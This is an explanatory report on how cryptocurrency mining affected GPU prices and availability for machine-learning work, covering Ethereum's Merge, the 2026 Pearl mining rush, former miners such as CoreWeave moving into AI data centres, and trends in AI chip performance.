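Nvidia had ordered chips and parts far in advance during the shortage, and in 2022 it had more than it could sell. Its gaming revenue fell 44% from the previous quarter to $2.04 billion in the three months to July. According to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results*, the company took a charge of $1.34 billion:

- about $570 million for stock it already had;
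- about $650 million for orders beyond what it now expected to need, and for penalties for cancelling orders or using less factory capacity than agreed;
- $122 million for expected warranty costs.

In a preliminary announcement on 8 August, Nvidia (2022) blamed long-term purchase commitments it had made during the component shortages. The first two items total $1.22 billion, about 21 times the $57 million Nvidia wrote off after the 2018 mining glut, although its quarterly revenue had only about doubled since then.

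Mining caused an unknown part of this. The charge covered data-centre products as well as gaming cards, and Nvidia said it could not accurately measure how much the decline in mining had reduced gaming demand. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia Q2 FY23 results* concluded that Nvidia had misread the cryptocurrency market for the second time, but that other markets had also left it with too much stock.

Nvidia responded by shipping fewer gaming products and helping its partners cut prices. Card prices therefore fell partly because Nvidia was clearing its own excess stock.

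### Mining other coins after the Merge

Miners could move their cards to other proof-of-work cryptocurrencies. Kiffer and colleagues measured how many did so by tracking the hash rates of these networks. Mining puzzles differ between networks, so they first converted each hash rate into its Ethereum equivalent. An RTX 3090, for example, makes 2.27 times as many attempts per second at Ergo's puzzle as at Ethereum's, but only 0.41 times as many at Ravencoin's. They compared speeds on 12 popular GPUs and chose the conversion that gave the lowest estimate of how much hardware had moved.

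| Coin | Minimum hash rate gained by 15 September | Share of Ethereum's 874 TH/s |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum Classic | 227 TH/s | 26% |
| Ergo | 50 TH/s | 6% |
| EthereumPoW, a new copy of Ethereum that kept mining | 46 TH/s | 5% |
| Ravencoin | 22 TH/s | 2% |
| Sixteen or so smaller coins | 13 TH/s | 2% |
| Total | 358 TH/s | 41% |

The new arrivals quickly made mining unprofitable. Ethereum Classic's hash rate rose from 50 to 308 TH/s, so each card's share of the rewards fell by about 84%. The day after the Merge, an RTX 3080 lost about a cent a day with electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU Mining No Longer Profitable After Ethereum Merge* (2022). An RTX 3090 made four cents a day and would have taken 61 years to pay for itself at that rate. Two days later, almost every card was losing money.

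Most of the miners who had switched soon gave up. Kiffer and colleagues found that by March 2023, the extra hash rate on the main networks had shrunk but was still at least 12% of Ethereum's hash rate before the Merge. Revenue for the same amount of mining was 87.7% lower than it had been on Ethereum. An RTX 3080 that earned $2.27 a day before the Merge would then earn about 28 cents, which would cover its electricity only if power cost about five cents per kilowatt-hour or less.

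Cheap electricity may explain some of the remaining mining. In online forums, the researchers also found miners who were betting that the coins would rise in value, believed in mining on principle, or used the heat to warm their buildings. Other owners rented out their cards or used them for AI. As much as 88% of Ethereum's former hash rate was no longer used to mine any of the main alternatives. Tom's Hardware estimated that about 20 million GPUs had been mining Ethereum, so more than 17 million may have stopped mining within six months.

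## What mining demand did to machine-learning work

Mining made graphics cards scarcer and more expensive for students, university groups and small companies that used them for machine learning. It had little effect on the laboratories that trained the largest models. It is hard to establish how much research mining delayed between 2020 and 2022. There is much better data on a smaller rush in May 2026 to mine a cryptocurrency called Pearl, though the size of its effect is still uncertain.

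### Who needed the cards

Students and university groups had the most to lose because miners could outbid them. A university group may also have a fixed grant and have to buy from approved suppliers, so it cannot always buy on eBay when those suppliers run out.

Groups that already owned cards could keep working throughout the shortage, so the harm fell mainly on people who were starting out or needed to expand. Dettmers (2023), in *Which GPU(s) to Get for Deep Learning*, describes a desktop computer that had run four RTX 2080 Ti cards, a 2018 model, for four years without problems. Fellow PhD students at the University of Washington used the same setup.

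Start-ups that built their own workstations faced the same prices but could usually afford them more easily. Four RTX 3090s cost $9,232 at the average street price of summer 2021, compared with $5,996 at list price. The extra $3,236 was a small expense for a company paying several engineers, and waiting months for the cards could do more damage.

Mining could make cheap GPUs harder to rent in two ways. Owners who rented out their graphics cards by the hour on marketplaces such as Vast.ai could mine with them instead. In September 2021 an RTX 3080 earned $11.75 a day from mining Ethereum, or 49 cents an hour, before electricity costs, so its owner had little reason to accept less from a researcher. Miners could also rent cards. Vast.ai's founder, Jake Cannell, said its customers were mainly cryptocurrency miners before the generative AI boom, according to *Amid an A.I. Chip Shortage, the GPU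 Rental Market Is Booming* (2024).

Large laboratories used A100s or Google's TPUs, which Ethereum miners had little reason to buy. TSMC made the A100's GPU and Samsung made the GPUs in the RTX 30 cards, so they did not compete for factory space. They also used different types of memory. Shortages of cheap parts such as power chips could still delay a server, but mining contributed little to those shortages.

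### What $10,000 would buy

Suppose a lab has $10,000 to spend on RTX 3080s and wants to do 98 card-days of work, which 14 cards can do in a week. The work consists of separate training runs that each fit on one card, such as trying the same model with many different settings.

| When the lab buys | Price per card | Cards | Time to finish the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| At list price | $699 | 14 | 7 days |
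| Summer 2021 | $1,661 | 6 | 16 days |
| December 2021 | $1,783 | 5 | 20 days |
| May 2022 | $899 | 11 | 9 days |
| Early September 2022 | $609 | 16 | 6 days |

At summer 2021 prices the lab gets 57% fewer cards than at list price, and each project takes more than twice as long.

The real difference would be a little smaller, because the lab must also buy computers to hold the cards. Dettmers warns that even four RTX 3080s, at 320 watts each, are very difficult to cool in one machine. If a computer without graphics cards costs $1,500 and holds four, the lab can afford eight cards at list price but only four at the street price, so the shortage halves its capacity.

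The lab could also wait for prices to fall. It could buy six cards on 1 August 2021 and start at once, or wait 410 days, until mid-September 2022, and buy 16. If it waited, its total computation would not catch up with what the six cards would have done until May 2023, about 22 months after the earlier purchase date. Waiting therefore made sense only for labs that did not need results soon, or that expected prices to fall much earlier than they did.

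Renting was cheaper for short projects. If owners charged only what they could earn by mining, $10,000 would rent six RTX 3080s for 142 days. A lab that needed them for less time would save money by renting, before counting electricity and the resale value of purchased cards. A lab with steady work for a year would do better to buy, even at the street price.

Older cards helped only a little, because their prices rose too. During an earlier slump in mining, people on the forum of fast.ai, which runs a free deep-learning course, discussed buying used mining cards instead of renting from Amazon. Most machine-learning software ran best on Nvidia's cards. But according to the thread *Used GPUs flood the market*, most of the cards for sale were AMD's, and Nvidia's GTX 1060 and 1070 still cost much more than they had a month before.

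A researcher who owned a card that could mine could use it to recover some of the purchase price. A student who bought an RTX 3080 at the street price of $1,661 and mined with it for 12 hours a day would have earned about $5.60 a day after electricity in September 2021. At that rate the card would have paid for itself in about ten months, with the other half of each day free for training models, but the student would still have needed the full price up front.

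### What researchers reported

The clearest case of scientists who could not get GPUs comes from the previous mining boom. In early 2018, researchers who search radio signals for evidence of extraterrestrial life wanted to expand their work at observatories in Green Bank, West Virginia, and Parkes, Australia. They use GPUs to scan many frequencies at once, and the Berkeley group alone had about 100 GPUs. Engadget reported that their chief scientist, Dan Werthimer, told the BBC they had the money but suppliers had no cards to sell. He said the problem had affected only orders from the previous couple of months.

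This group was analysing signals rather than training neural networks, but it bought the same hardware as many machine-learning labs. The lab with $10,000 would have been able to buy fewer cards at higher prices, whereas this group could not get the latest cards from its suppliers at all. It is unclear from this case how long the delay lasted or whether the group missed any observations because of it.

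The evidence for 2020 to 2022 is mostly indirect. Resale prices show what a lab would have had to pay, and buying guides show which cards researchers wanted, but neither shows how many labs postponed experiments, switched to smaller models or gave up. Any figure for lost research would be a guess without purchasing records from those years or a survey that asked labs what they had planned to buy and what they did when they could not buy it.

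Mining caused only part of the price rise. Without mining, a lab that could afford six cards in 2021 could have bought more, but probably not the full 14.

### The Pearl rush of May 2026

Pearl's mining puzzle consists of matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks. Its developer, Pearl Research Labs, calls this "proof of useful work" because a GPU could in principle serve an AI customer and earn coins with the same arithmetic. The network launched on 27 April 2026, according to *Pearl (PRL)*, an article by Philpot (2026) for the mining company Luxor.

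One attempt at the puzzle works as follows:

1. The miner chooses two large grids of whole numbers between −64 and 64, and commits to them by publishing a hash.
2. The miner's computer uses that hash to generate some noise and adds it to the grids.
3. The GPU multiplies the two noisy grids in small blocks.
4. The computer hashes the results. If the final number is below a target, the miner wins new coins.

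Other computers check that the multiplication is correct, but not that the numbers came from an AI model, so miners can use random numbers. Basu (2026), in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, tested this with a home-made mining program, and a mining pool accepted 44 of its results. Basu also searched the most popular mining program and found 4,803 pieces of text related to mining but none related to AI software. While running, the program used less than 4 GB of the GPU's memory and showed no sign of having loaded a model. At least one company, the cloud provider Together AI, combined Pearl mining with answering customers' requests, but most miners did not.

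Ethereum mining was limited by memory bandwidth. Pearl mining used less than 30% of a GPU's memory bandwidth but kept its arithmetic circuits 95 to 100% busy. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, earned about eight times as many coins per hour as an RTX 3090 and cost about seven and a half times as much to rent, so Pearl miners had a reason to compete for data-centre chips as well.

A program for mining Pearl on ordinary graphics cards came out on 15 May, the same day Together AI announced its partnership with Pearl. The coin's price rose from $0.30 on 22 May to a peak of about $1.70 on 28 May. According to Tom's Hardware's *New AI-compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush* (2026), most miners rented RTX 4090s and 5090s by the hour instead of buying cards, so another shortage in shops was unlikely. Basu estimated that the whole network was equivalent to about 320,000 RTX 3090s,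 less than 2% of the roughly 20 million GPUs that had mined Ethereum.

Rents were more sensitive, because marketplaces for cheap GPUs are small. Basu compared rents and use on Vast.ai before and after miners arrived:

| Card | Hourly rent before | Hourly rent after | Change in rent | Share of cards in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3070 | $0.05 | $0.09 | +80% | 56% → 92% |
| RTX 3080 | $0.09 | $0.12 | +42% | 49% → 95% |
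| RTX 3090 | $0.15 | $0.20 | +31% | 60% → 97% |
| RTX A4000 (a workstation card) | $0.09 | $0.12 | +40% | 47% → 87% |
| RTX 4090 | $0.34 | $0.51 | +53% | 64% → 97% |
| Basu's average for cheap GPUs | | | +38% | 57% → 94% |

Demand for AI was also growing, so mining may not account for all of the 38% rise. Basu therefore used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a group that should not have been affected. Rents for data-centre GPUs such as the H100 rose by about 15% over the same period. If AI demand alone would have raised rents for cheap GPUs by 15% too, mining accounts for the remaining 23 percentage points.

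Basu then calculated the cost for about 2,000 cheap machines on Vast.ai at a starting rent of 15 cents an hour:

2,000 machines × $0.15 × 8,760 hours in a year × 23% ≈ $604,000,

or roughly $600,000 a year.

The extra cost was small for an individual. By Basu's figures, a researcher who used 100 GPU-hours a month paid $21 instead of $15, and mining's 23 percentage points account for $3.45 of the extra $6. Availability changed more, with 860 of 2,000 machines free when 57% were in use but only 120 free at 94%. This may have been a bigger problem than the rent for a researcher who needed a dozen identical cards at once.

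### How reliable the estimate is

Miners used data-centre GPUs, although the comparison assumes they did not. Pearl's original mining program ran only on the H100 and the newer H200, according to *What is Pearl?*, a page by AlphaPool, the mining pool that Basu studied. Of the 8,012 mining computers in Basu's sample, 289 (3.6%) were at least as fast as an H100. They supplied roughly 15% of the sample's hash rate, if each computer ran at about the middle of its speed range. Some of them may have had several slower cards, which would look like one H100 in these data. Still, at the coin's peak price, an H100 earned more than twice its rent. If mining caused part of the 15% rise for data-centre GPUs, subtracting the whole rise understates mining's effect on cheap cards. If mining caused all of it, the effect on cheap cards would be the full 38%.

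The method also assumes that the two groups of rents would have risen equally without Pearl, but they had not been moving together before. RTX 3090 rents had been flat for six months, while H100 rents had already risen by 40% because of AI demand, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which tracks one-year contracts. Basu treats the flat RTX 3090 rents as support for the assumption, but they cannot show that H100 rents behaved the same way. The true effect of mining was larger than 23 points if AI demand affects H100s more than cheap cards, and smaller if AI customers who could not get H100s moved to cheaper cards in May.

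Sources also disagree about when Pearl launched. Basu dates the launch to about March 2026 and attributes to Pearl a gradual rise in RTX 3090 use from 57% to 77% before mid-May. But Philpot and Tom's Hardware both put the launch in late April, and the standard program did not run on an RTX 3090 for the first few weeks. Unless many miners had private software, something else caused most of that increase, probably demand from AI users. About half of the total rise in RTX 3090 use happened before the public program for graphics cards came out.

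But rents began to climb only after that program appeared. By one of Basu's measures, the median rent for an RTX 3090 rose from 14.5 cents to 27.6 cents within two weeks. This is the best evidence that mining mattered. The earlier growth in use may have made the jump larger by leaving fewer idle machines when the miners arrived.

The size of the rise also depends on the measure. A rise from 14.5 to 27.6 cents is 90%, but Basu's table of rents shows 31% for the same card. On 31 May the median asking price was higher, at 34 cents, perhaps because miners had already taken the cheapest machines. Rents for the five cards in the table rose by a simple average of 49%, and Basu does not explain how the 38% was calculated.

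The yearly cost is less certain than the rise in rents, because it extends a few weeks of data to a full year. It also counts every machine, including those that miners rented. Basu attributes the entire growth in use to mining, which comes to 740 machines. Other customers would then have been renting the remaining 1,140 or so machines in use. Only their extra rent is a cost to researchers and other non-miners:

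| Rise due to mining | Machines counted | Period | Extra rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | All 2,000 | One year | $604,000 |
| 23% | 1,140 not used by miners | One year | $345,000 |
| 38% | 1,140 not used by miners | One year | $569,000 |
| 23% | 1,140 not used by miners | 15 to 31 May | $15,000 |

Most of the $600,000 went to the machines' owners as higher rents, so it was a transfer and not, as Basu calls it, a deadweight loss (a loss that benefits nobody). The waste was the electricity and GPU time used to multiply random numbers, plus any research that people gave up because of the higher rents.

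The figures do not show that anyone gave up research. The 740 machines match the number that went from idle to busy, so the calculation assumes that other customers rented as many machines as before. Mike San Miguel, who sells GPUs for Luxor, argued that Pearl best suited GPUs without the fast networking needed for large-scale AI training, and that these GPUs had little place in the AI rental market. But mining did take GPUs away from AI users in one case Basu describes, in which a miner moved five RTX 5090s from an AI rental service to Pearl and reported earning $220 a day.

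Whether rents would have stayed high depended on how long miners made a profit, and Basu reports conflicting results on this. Some assume a coin price of $0.21, at which a miner renting an RTX 3090 loses 72% of the rental cost. Others assume $0.76, the price in early June, at which the loss is only 1%. At the peak price of $1.70, the miner would have made a profit of 121%. All of these figures assume a low rent of 20 cents an hour. At the median asking price of 34 cents, the miner would have lost 42% even with the coin at $0.76.

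Basu's mining test did much worse than these calculations predicted. Renting several RTX 3090s for about eight hours cost $5.70 and earned 1.25 coins. At $0.76 each, the coins were worth 95 cents, so the test lost 83% of the rental cost. At the earnings rate in Basu's table, the rental should have produced five to nine coins. The coin price alone cannot explain a gap this large. The pool may not yet have paid out everything the cards had earned.

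### Pearl and GPU rents after June 2026

Mining Pearl soon became much less profitable. The coin fell from $0.76 on 3 June to $0.56 on 22 June, according to Kryptex. More computing power also joined the network, which reduced each card's share of the coins. Tom's Hardware had reported that an RTX 5090's estimated revenue fell from $33.80 a day to $17.19. By 22 June the estimate was $6.91, or $5.71 after electricity, according to another tracker, *Pearl Mining Hardware*. Renting the card to AI users brought in $12.39, so an owner who could find a customer had good reason to stop mining.

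Even so, the network's hash rate rose from 24 quintillion attempts per second at the end of May to 45.5 quintillion on 19 July, according to Kryptex's *PRL mining pool*. Some miners may have had very cheap electricity or GPUs they could not rent out, and better software could also have raised the hash rate without more GPUs. The growth therefore does not show that miners were still taking machines from researchers.

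It is less clear how rents for the cheapest cards changed. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median rent for GPUs released since 2024 rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for GPUs released between 2020 and 2023 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60. But the older group includes expensive accelerators such as the H100 and A100, so its median cannot show whether an RTX 3080 still cost 12 cents an hour or had returned to 9 cents.

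By then the AI industry had become a much larger competitor for newer cards than Pearl was. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026) reports that the cheapest RTX 5090s on sale in the United States cost more than $5,000 in September 2026, up from a launch price of $1,999, as the cards went into AI servers in bulk.

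## Where mining cards, sites and companies went after 2022

The Merge ended the main source of income from roughly 20 million GPUs. Two months later, the release of ChatGPT set off a rush for AI computing. The companies leading that rush had little use for most of the old mining cards, but they later paid billions of dollars for access to large electricity connections, many of which belonged to Bitcoin miners.

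### Which assets suited AI

An ordinary GeForce card can still train neural networks after years of mining, unless it has worn out, but its memory limits the size of the models. The 10 GB on an RTX 3080 can hold at most five billion parameters in 16-bit format, and far fewer during training. Many miners had AMD cards, which worked less well with machine-learning software. Nvidia's licence kept large miners from renting out their GeForce cards for AI. Harper expected industrial miners to move some cards to other heavy computing, and small miners to sell or scrap any cards they did not use to mine other coins.

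Mining cards also lack fast connections. A miner's computer sends each card a short block summary and occasionally gets back a winning number, so a very slow link is enough. Nvidia's CMP 170HX mining card can exchange about 2 GB/s, counting both directions, compared with 64 GB/s for an ordinary graphics card and 600 GB/s for an A100 with NVLink. Suppose several cards train a model with 1.5 billion parameters together, and each card must send 3 GB of updates and receive another 3 GB after every step. The exchange takes about three seconds on the mining card, a tenth of a second on the graphics card and a hundredth of a second on the A100.

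Bitcoin's specialised chips cannot run neural networks because they are wired for only one calculation. They have no circuits for multiplying matrices and no memory for a model's parameters. But any kind of computer can use a Bitcoin site's land, electrical transformers and grid connection, which may supply hundreds of megawatts.

Mining buildings are often too basic for AI work. CoreWeave, a former Ethereum miner that now rents out AI chips, once ran gaming cards in a warehouse without air conditioning, according to All Global News' *CoreWeave IPO*. A miner whose machines stop for an hour loses only an hour's income, so elaborate cooling and backup power are rarely worth the cost. But during an outage, an AI customer could lose part of a training run on thousands of chips or leave its users without a service. Converting a site therefore usually means building new halls with better cooling,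 backup power and fast data lines.

AI hosting is also easier to finance. A miner's income depends on the price of a coin, whereas an AI customer may sign a lease for 12 years or more, which the site's owner can show to a lender. Mining staff know how to find cheap power and keep thousands of machines running, but they have less experience with the networks and software that AI customers need.

### What the CMP 170HX can do

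Nvidia built the CMP 170HX around a cut-down version of the A100's GPU, so it might seem suited to AI work. In 2025 Xing tested one in a small PC, partly to see whether such cards could help in places like mainland China, where US export rules block Nvidia's best accelerators. The table shows speeds in trillions of operations per second, and the theoretical figures exclude the Tensor Cores.

| Number format | Theoretical speed | Measured speed | With a workaround |
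|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 12.6 | 0.39 | 6.2 |
| 16-bit, in simple test programs | 50.5 | Close to the theoretical speed | No change |
| 16-bit, in PyTorch | 50.5 | 6.3 | No practical fix |
| 64-bit | 6.3 | About 0.19 | No gain |
| 32-bit whole numbers | – | Not significantly restricted | – |

Nvidia had slowed an instruction called the fused multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third in a single step. Neural network computation consists largely of such steps. Ethash uses only whole-number and logical operations, so the restriction did not slow Ethash mining. A workaround from a hobbyist's blog is to compile software so that it multiplies and adds separately. This made 32-bit arithmetic about 16 times as fast, but still only half the theoretical speed, because each step now took two instructions.

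The 16-bit result matters most for AI. PyTorch, a widely used program for building neural networks, reached only an eighth of the card's theoretical speed excluding its Tensor Cores. An A100 can do 312 trillion operations per second with Tensor Cores, so a version with 65% as many cores should manage about 202 trillion, and PyTorch reached 3% of that. Xing suspects that software cannot use the card's Tensor Cores at all. For 64-bit arithmetic, the paper's graph shows about 1/33 of the theoretical speed, while its text gives 1/64. Either would make the card nearly useless for scientific calculations that need this precision.

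Nvidia left the memory bandwidth intact at 1,493 GB/s, nearly twice that of an RTX 3080, and this helps with language models. Xing ran Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, in six versions that used different numbers of bits per parameter. The expected speeds came from an A100's results, scaled down for the mining card's fewer cores or slightly lower bandwidth:

- Reading a prompt, which depends on fast arithmetic, ran at 14 to 45% of the expected speed even with the workaround.
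- Writing an answer, which depends more on bandwidth, ran at 39 to 78% without the workaround. With it, the compressed versions reached 50 to 78%.

The card's energy efficiency when writing answers was similar to the A100's, although the workaround reduced it.

The card is therefore still useful for running small language models, and for simulations that depend on memory bandwidth and fit into 8 GB. At four bits per parameter, 8 GB could hold almost 16 billion parameters, minus the space needed for working data. The owner needs to know how to modify GPU software. The card is poorly suited to training because it runs PyTorch slowly and has a slow connection.

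These cards could have done little to ease a shortage of AI chips. Xing roughly estimates that Nvidia sold between 12,000 and 37,000 of them. At the speed measured in PyTorch, 37,000 cards would provide as much 16-bit arithmetic as about 750 A100s at peak speed.

A shortage can make old chips more valuable. CoreWeave's management said that its older A100- and H100-generation GPUs cost customers 30 to 50% more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*).

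### CoreWeave's path from mining to AI

CoreWeave says it began in 2016 with one GPU on a pool table in a Manhattan office, where its founders mined their first Ethereum block. They were working for an investment company that bet on natural gas prices, according to Runtime's *How CoreWeave went all-in on Nvidia to take on Big Cloud*. The business became Atlantic Crypto in 2017 (Fortune, 2025). When cryptocurrency prices slumped in 2018 and 2019, it bought hardware from struggling miners and grew to tens of thousands of GPUs in seven facilities.

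CoreWeave's founders chose GPUs over Bitcoin machines partly because GPUs had other uses, according to TBPN Digest's (2025) summary of an interview with co-founder Brian Venturo. Their first business outside mining was a service that produced images for users of Blender, a 3D-graphics program. About 1,000 people signed up on the first day, and mining income meanwhile helped cover the company's costs. Then an acquaintance asked whether a friend could use the GPUs to run the AI model behind a text adventure game. Work with EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, later led to bigger customers such as Stability AI, according to Best of AI's *CoreWeave co-founder explains* (2025).

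By 2021 CoreWeave was selling cloud computing, had raised $50 million from the investment firm Magnetar Capital and had become a preferred partner of Nvidia. Runtime reports that the partnership helped it get scarce GPUs around the time of the Merge. The Merge therefore sped up CoreWeave's move from mining to cloud computing, which was already well under way.

CoreWeave was a small miner by 2022. Mining still supplied 61% of its revenue that year, but this was only $9.7 million out of $15.8 million, according to The Block's *CoreWeave previously mined Ethereum* (2025). Ethereum miners received about 13,000 new coins a day until the Merge, worth about $7.4 billion for the year at an average price of around $2,200, so CoreWeave's share was little more than 0.1%. A co-founder has said that the company was once the world's largest Ethereum miner, for about two and a half years, with 50,000 gaming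 cards at its peak. Runtime calls it the largest in the United States at one point.

CoreWeave's revenue rose to $229 million in 2023 and $1.9 billion in 2024. At the end of 2024 it had more than 250,000 GPUs in 32 data centres, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI-focused cloud computing provider CoreWeave files for an estimated $3.5 billion IPO* (2025). In the third quarter of 2026, revenue was $3.66 billion. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026), which draws on the company's results and quarterly filing, reports that CoreWeave had more than 1.7 gigawatts (GW) of power in use and more than 4.6 GW under contract. Customers had committed to spending an estimated $132.5 billion.

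Borrowing paid for most of this growth. By the end of 2024, CoreWeave had raised $12.9 billion through loans backed by its assets, more than a thousand times its 2022 mining revenue. By September 2026 it owed $46.9 billion. Its net interest for the quarter was $846 million, about four times its operating income of $207 million. Some of its bonds recently yielded more than 16% (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*). The company now plans to get most of the capital it needs for 2027 from customer prepayments and from suppliers such as Nvidia.

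Before AI demand took off, mining had given CoreWeave experience with large numbers of GPUs, a relationship with Nvidia, and enough income to try other services. Venturo, a co-founder, argues that few people can run hundreds of thousands of GPUs reliably and that rivals are 12 to 24 months behind. He has an interest in saying so, and most of CoreWeave's experience at that scale comes from AI, not mining.

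### Bitcoin sites as AI data centres

CoreWeave also turned to Bitcoin miners for space. In March 2024 it agreed to lease 16 megawatts (MW) from the mining company Core Scientific in a deal worth up to $100 million, according to Turing Post. A 200 MW deal followed in June. By February 2025 CoreWeave had contracted about 590 MW at six Core Scientific sites, for an expected $10.2 billion over 12 years.

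In July 2025 CoreWeave agreed to buy Core Scientific for $9 billion, as Weiss (2025) reported in *CoreWeave's $9 billion acquisition of Core Scientific provides an AI road map*. But Core Scientific was still publishing its own results in November 2026. Its hosting revenue in the third quarter was $215.4 million, nearly 60% more than in the second, and it was billing customers for 485 MW, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026).

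On 1 December 2026, Hut 8, which once spent $30 million on GPUs to mine Ethereum, announced an 18-year, $7.2 billion lease with an unnamed AI developer. The site will use about 200 MW from a grid connection that is already live, and Hut 8 aims to finish the site in the second quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out* (2026). The deal brought the total value of Hut 8's AI leases to about $35.4 billion, according to CoinLab's *Hut 8 signs 18-year, $7.2B AI data center lease* (2026).

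The contracts can be compared by dividing their value by their length and power:

| Landlord | Value | Length | Power | Average per MW per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific, leasing to CoreWeave | $10.2 billion | 12 years | 590 MW | $1.4 million |
| Hut 8, leasing to an unnamed AI developer | $7.2 billion | 18 years | 200 MW | $2.0 million |

Live grid connections have become scarcer since early 2025, which may explain Hut 8's higher rate, but the two leases may also cover different buildings and services.

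Other miners are at an earlier stage. Cipher Digital received its first AI lease income in the third quarter of 2026, under a contract worth $9.1 billion, according to NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026). The value of such a lease is spread over many years and depends on the landlord finishing the site and the tenant staying in business.

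### How much AI computing owes to mining

TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2026) argues that Ethereum's Merge pushed companies with GPUs, power and operating experience towards AI just as demand for AI took off. It suggests that if Ethereum mining had continued, GPUs might have kept mining instead of training models.

The argument is weakest for GPUs. Ethereum miners had mostly used gaming cards, so the Merge freed few of the accelerators that train large models. Harper valued all the GPUs used for Ethereum mining at $7.19 billion. CoreWeave alone spent about twice that, $14.5 billion, on equipment and construction in the third quarter of 2026. Continued mining could still have hurt AI, because TSMC made the GPUs for both the H100 and Nvidia's next graphics cards, the RTX 40 series. If miners had ordered heavily, they might have competed with AI companies for TSMC's factory capacity.

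The argument is stronger for power. By late 2026 CoreWeave had contracts for about 2.9 GW that it could not yet use, and Global Data Center Hub describes power as the industry's bottleneck. But the large sites came mainly from Bitcoin mining, while Ethereum mining raised the price of graphics cards in 2021. The benefit of the sites therefore cannot be set against the harm to machine-learning work, because the higher card prices did not help fund the grid connections that AI later used.

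CoreWeave is the best example of a lasting benefit from Ethereum mining. But accelerators were scarce in 2023, so without CoreWeave, other cloud companies would probably have bought most of the same chips. CoreWeave did affect who could use the chips and at what price. Runtime reports that the company charged much less than Amazon, Microsoft and Google and served start-ups that needed GPUs quickly.

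Former miners supply a useful but small part of the world's AI computing. AI data centres worldwide use tens of gigawatts, so CoreWeave's 1.7 GW is probably less than a tenth of the total. Much of CoreWeave's power is in buildings that never housed miners. Core Scientific's 485 MW would be 28% of CoreWeave's running power if CoreWeave rented all of it. Hut 8's new lease will add 200 MW to what miners supply.

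Without the miners, AI companies would have built some of this capacity elsewhere, but later. If a new site took three years longer to get power than a converted one, converting 590 MW would provide 1,770 megawatt-years of extra computing, about as much as CoreWeave's entire running capacity provides in a year. The advantage would end after those three years, and it would be smaller if the miners had taken grid capacity that an AI company could otherwise have secured.

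## Chip performance per dollar and per watt, and what a shortage does to it

In summer 2021 an RTX 3080 cost 2.38 times its list price. At the rate AI chips have improved since 2023, about two years of progress would offset that markup. The markup disappeared in about a year, and chips kept improving in the meantime. A short shortage therefore reduces how much computing buyers can do while it lasts, but has little effect on how much they can buy per dollar a few years later.

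### What makes AI chips faster

Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, estimates in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024) that the speed at which a single Nvidia chip can run neural networks rose about 5,000-fold between 2012 and 2024. He divides the gain among five causes:

| Cause | Gain |
|---|---|
| Number formats with fewer bits | 32 times |
| Instructions that do more arithmetic at once | 12.5 times |
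| Better manufacturing processes | 3 times |
| Skipping zeros | 2 times |
| Larger chips | 2 times |
| All five multiplied together | 4,800 times |

Better manufacturing makes transistors smaller, so more of them fit on a chip and each uses less energy. The A100's GPU has 54 billion transistors. Nvidia's newest GPU, Rubin, has 336 billion, according to Wccftech, on two pieces of silicon, each about as large as a factory can print. Each piece holds about three times as many transistors as the A100 did six years earlier.

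Matrix units such as Tensor Cores save energy by doing more arithmetic per instruction. By Dally's figures, a simple multiply-and-add takes 1.5 picojoules, but fetching the instruction and its data takes another 30. A Tensor Core instruction uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic and the same 30 for fetching, so most of the energy goes into useful work. The first Tensor Cores, in 2017, did 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle.

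Memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) tracked 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. Peak speed on 16-bit numbers grew by 62% a year, while memory bandwidth grew by 23%. Much of the bandwidth growth came from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips right beside the GPU. When Nvidia introduced HBM in 2016, the highest bandwidth among its data-centre GPUs more than doubled, from 333 to 732 GB/s.

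The links between chips have improved more slowly than computing speed or memory bandwidth. Compared with the A100, Rubin does about 13 times as many 16-bit operations per second and has 9 times the memory bandwidth, but its connection to other GPUs is 5 times as fast. A model that has to exchange a lot of data between chips may therefore speed up by much less than 13 times.

### Fewer bits per number

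A 16-bit format can represent 65,536 different values, an 8-bit format 256 and a 4-bit format 16. Neural networks often tolerate this loss of precision. Halving the number of bits lets the same memory hold twice as many numbers and the same wires carry twice as many at a time, and the circuits that multiply them can be smaller.

The A100 shows the effect. Its peak speeds come from Nvidia's datasheet and from slides published by ACM, a society for computing professionals. The last column divides its memory bandwidth of 2,039 GB/s by the size of a language model with three billion parameters, which gives the maximum number of tokens per second the chip could generate for one user.

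| Bits per number | Peak speed, trillion operations per second | Size of the model | Tokens per second, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 312 | 6 GB | 340 |
| 8 | 624 | 3 GB | 680 |
| 4 | 1,248 | 1.5 GB | 1,359 |

Each halving doubles the peak speed because the circuits do more arithmetic, and doubles the writing speed because there is less data to read. Writing a token takes about six billion operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. At 340 tokens a second, that is about 2 trillion operations a second, or less than 1% of the chip's peak. Serving many users at once uses far more of that peak.

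Real speed can fall short for other reasons. Some steps need more precision, so they stay in a larger format. If these steps take 20% of the original running time and everything else runs twice as fast, the whole job runs 1.67 times as fast. Del Sozzo and colleagues add that published peak speeds assume a clock rate that a chip can hold only briefly before it gets too hot.

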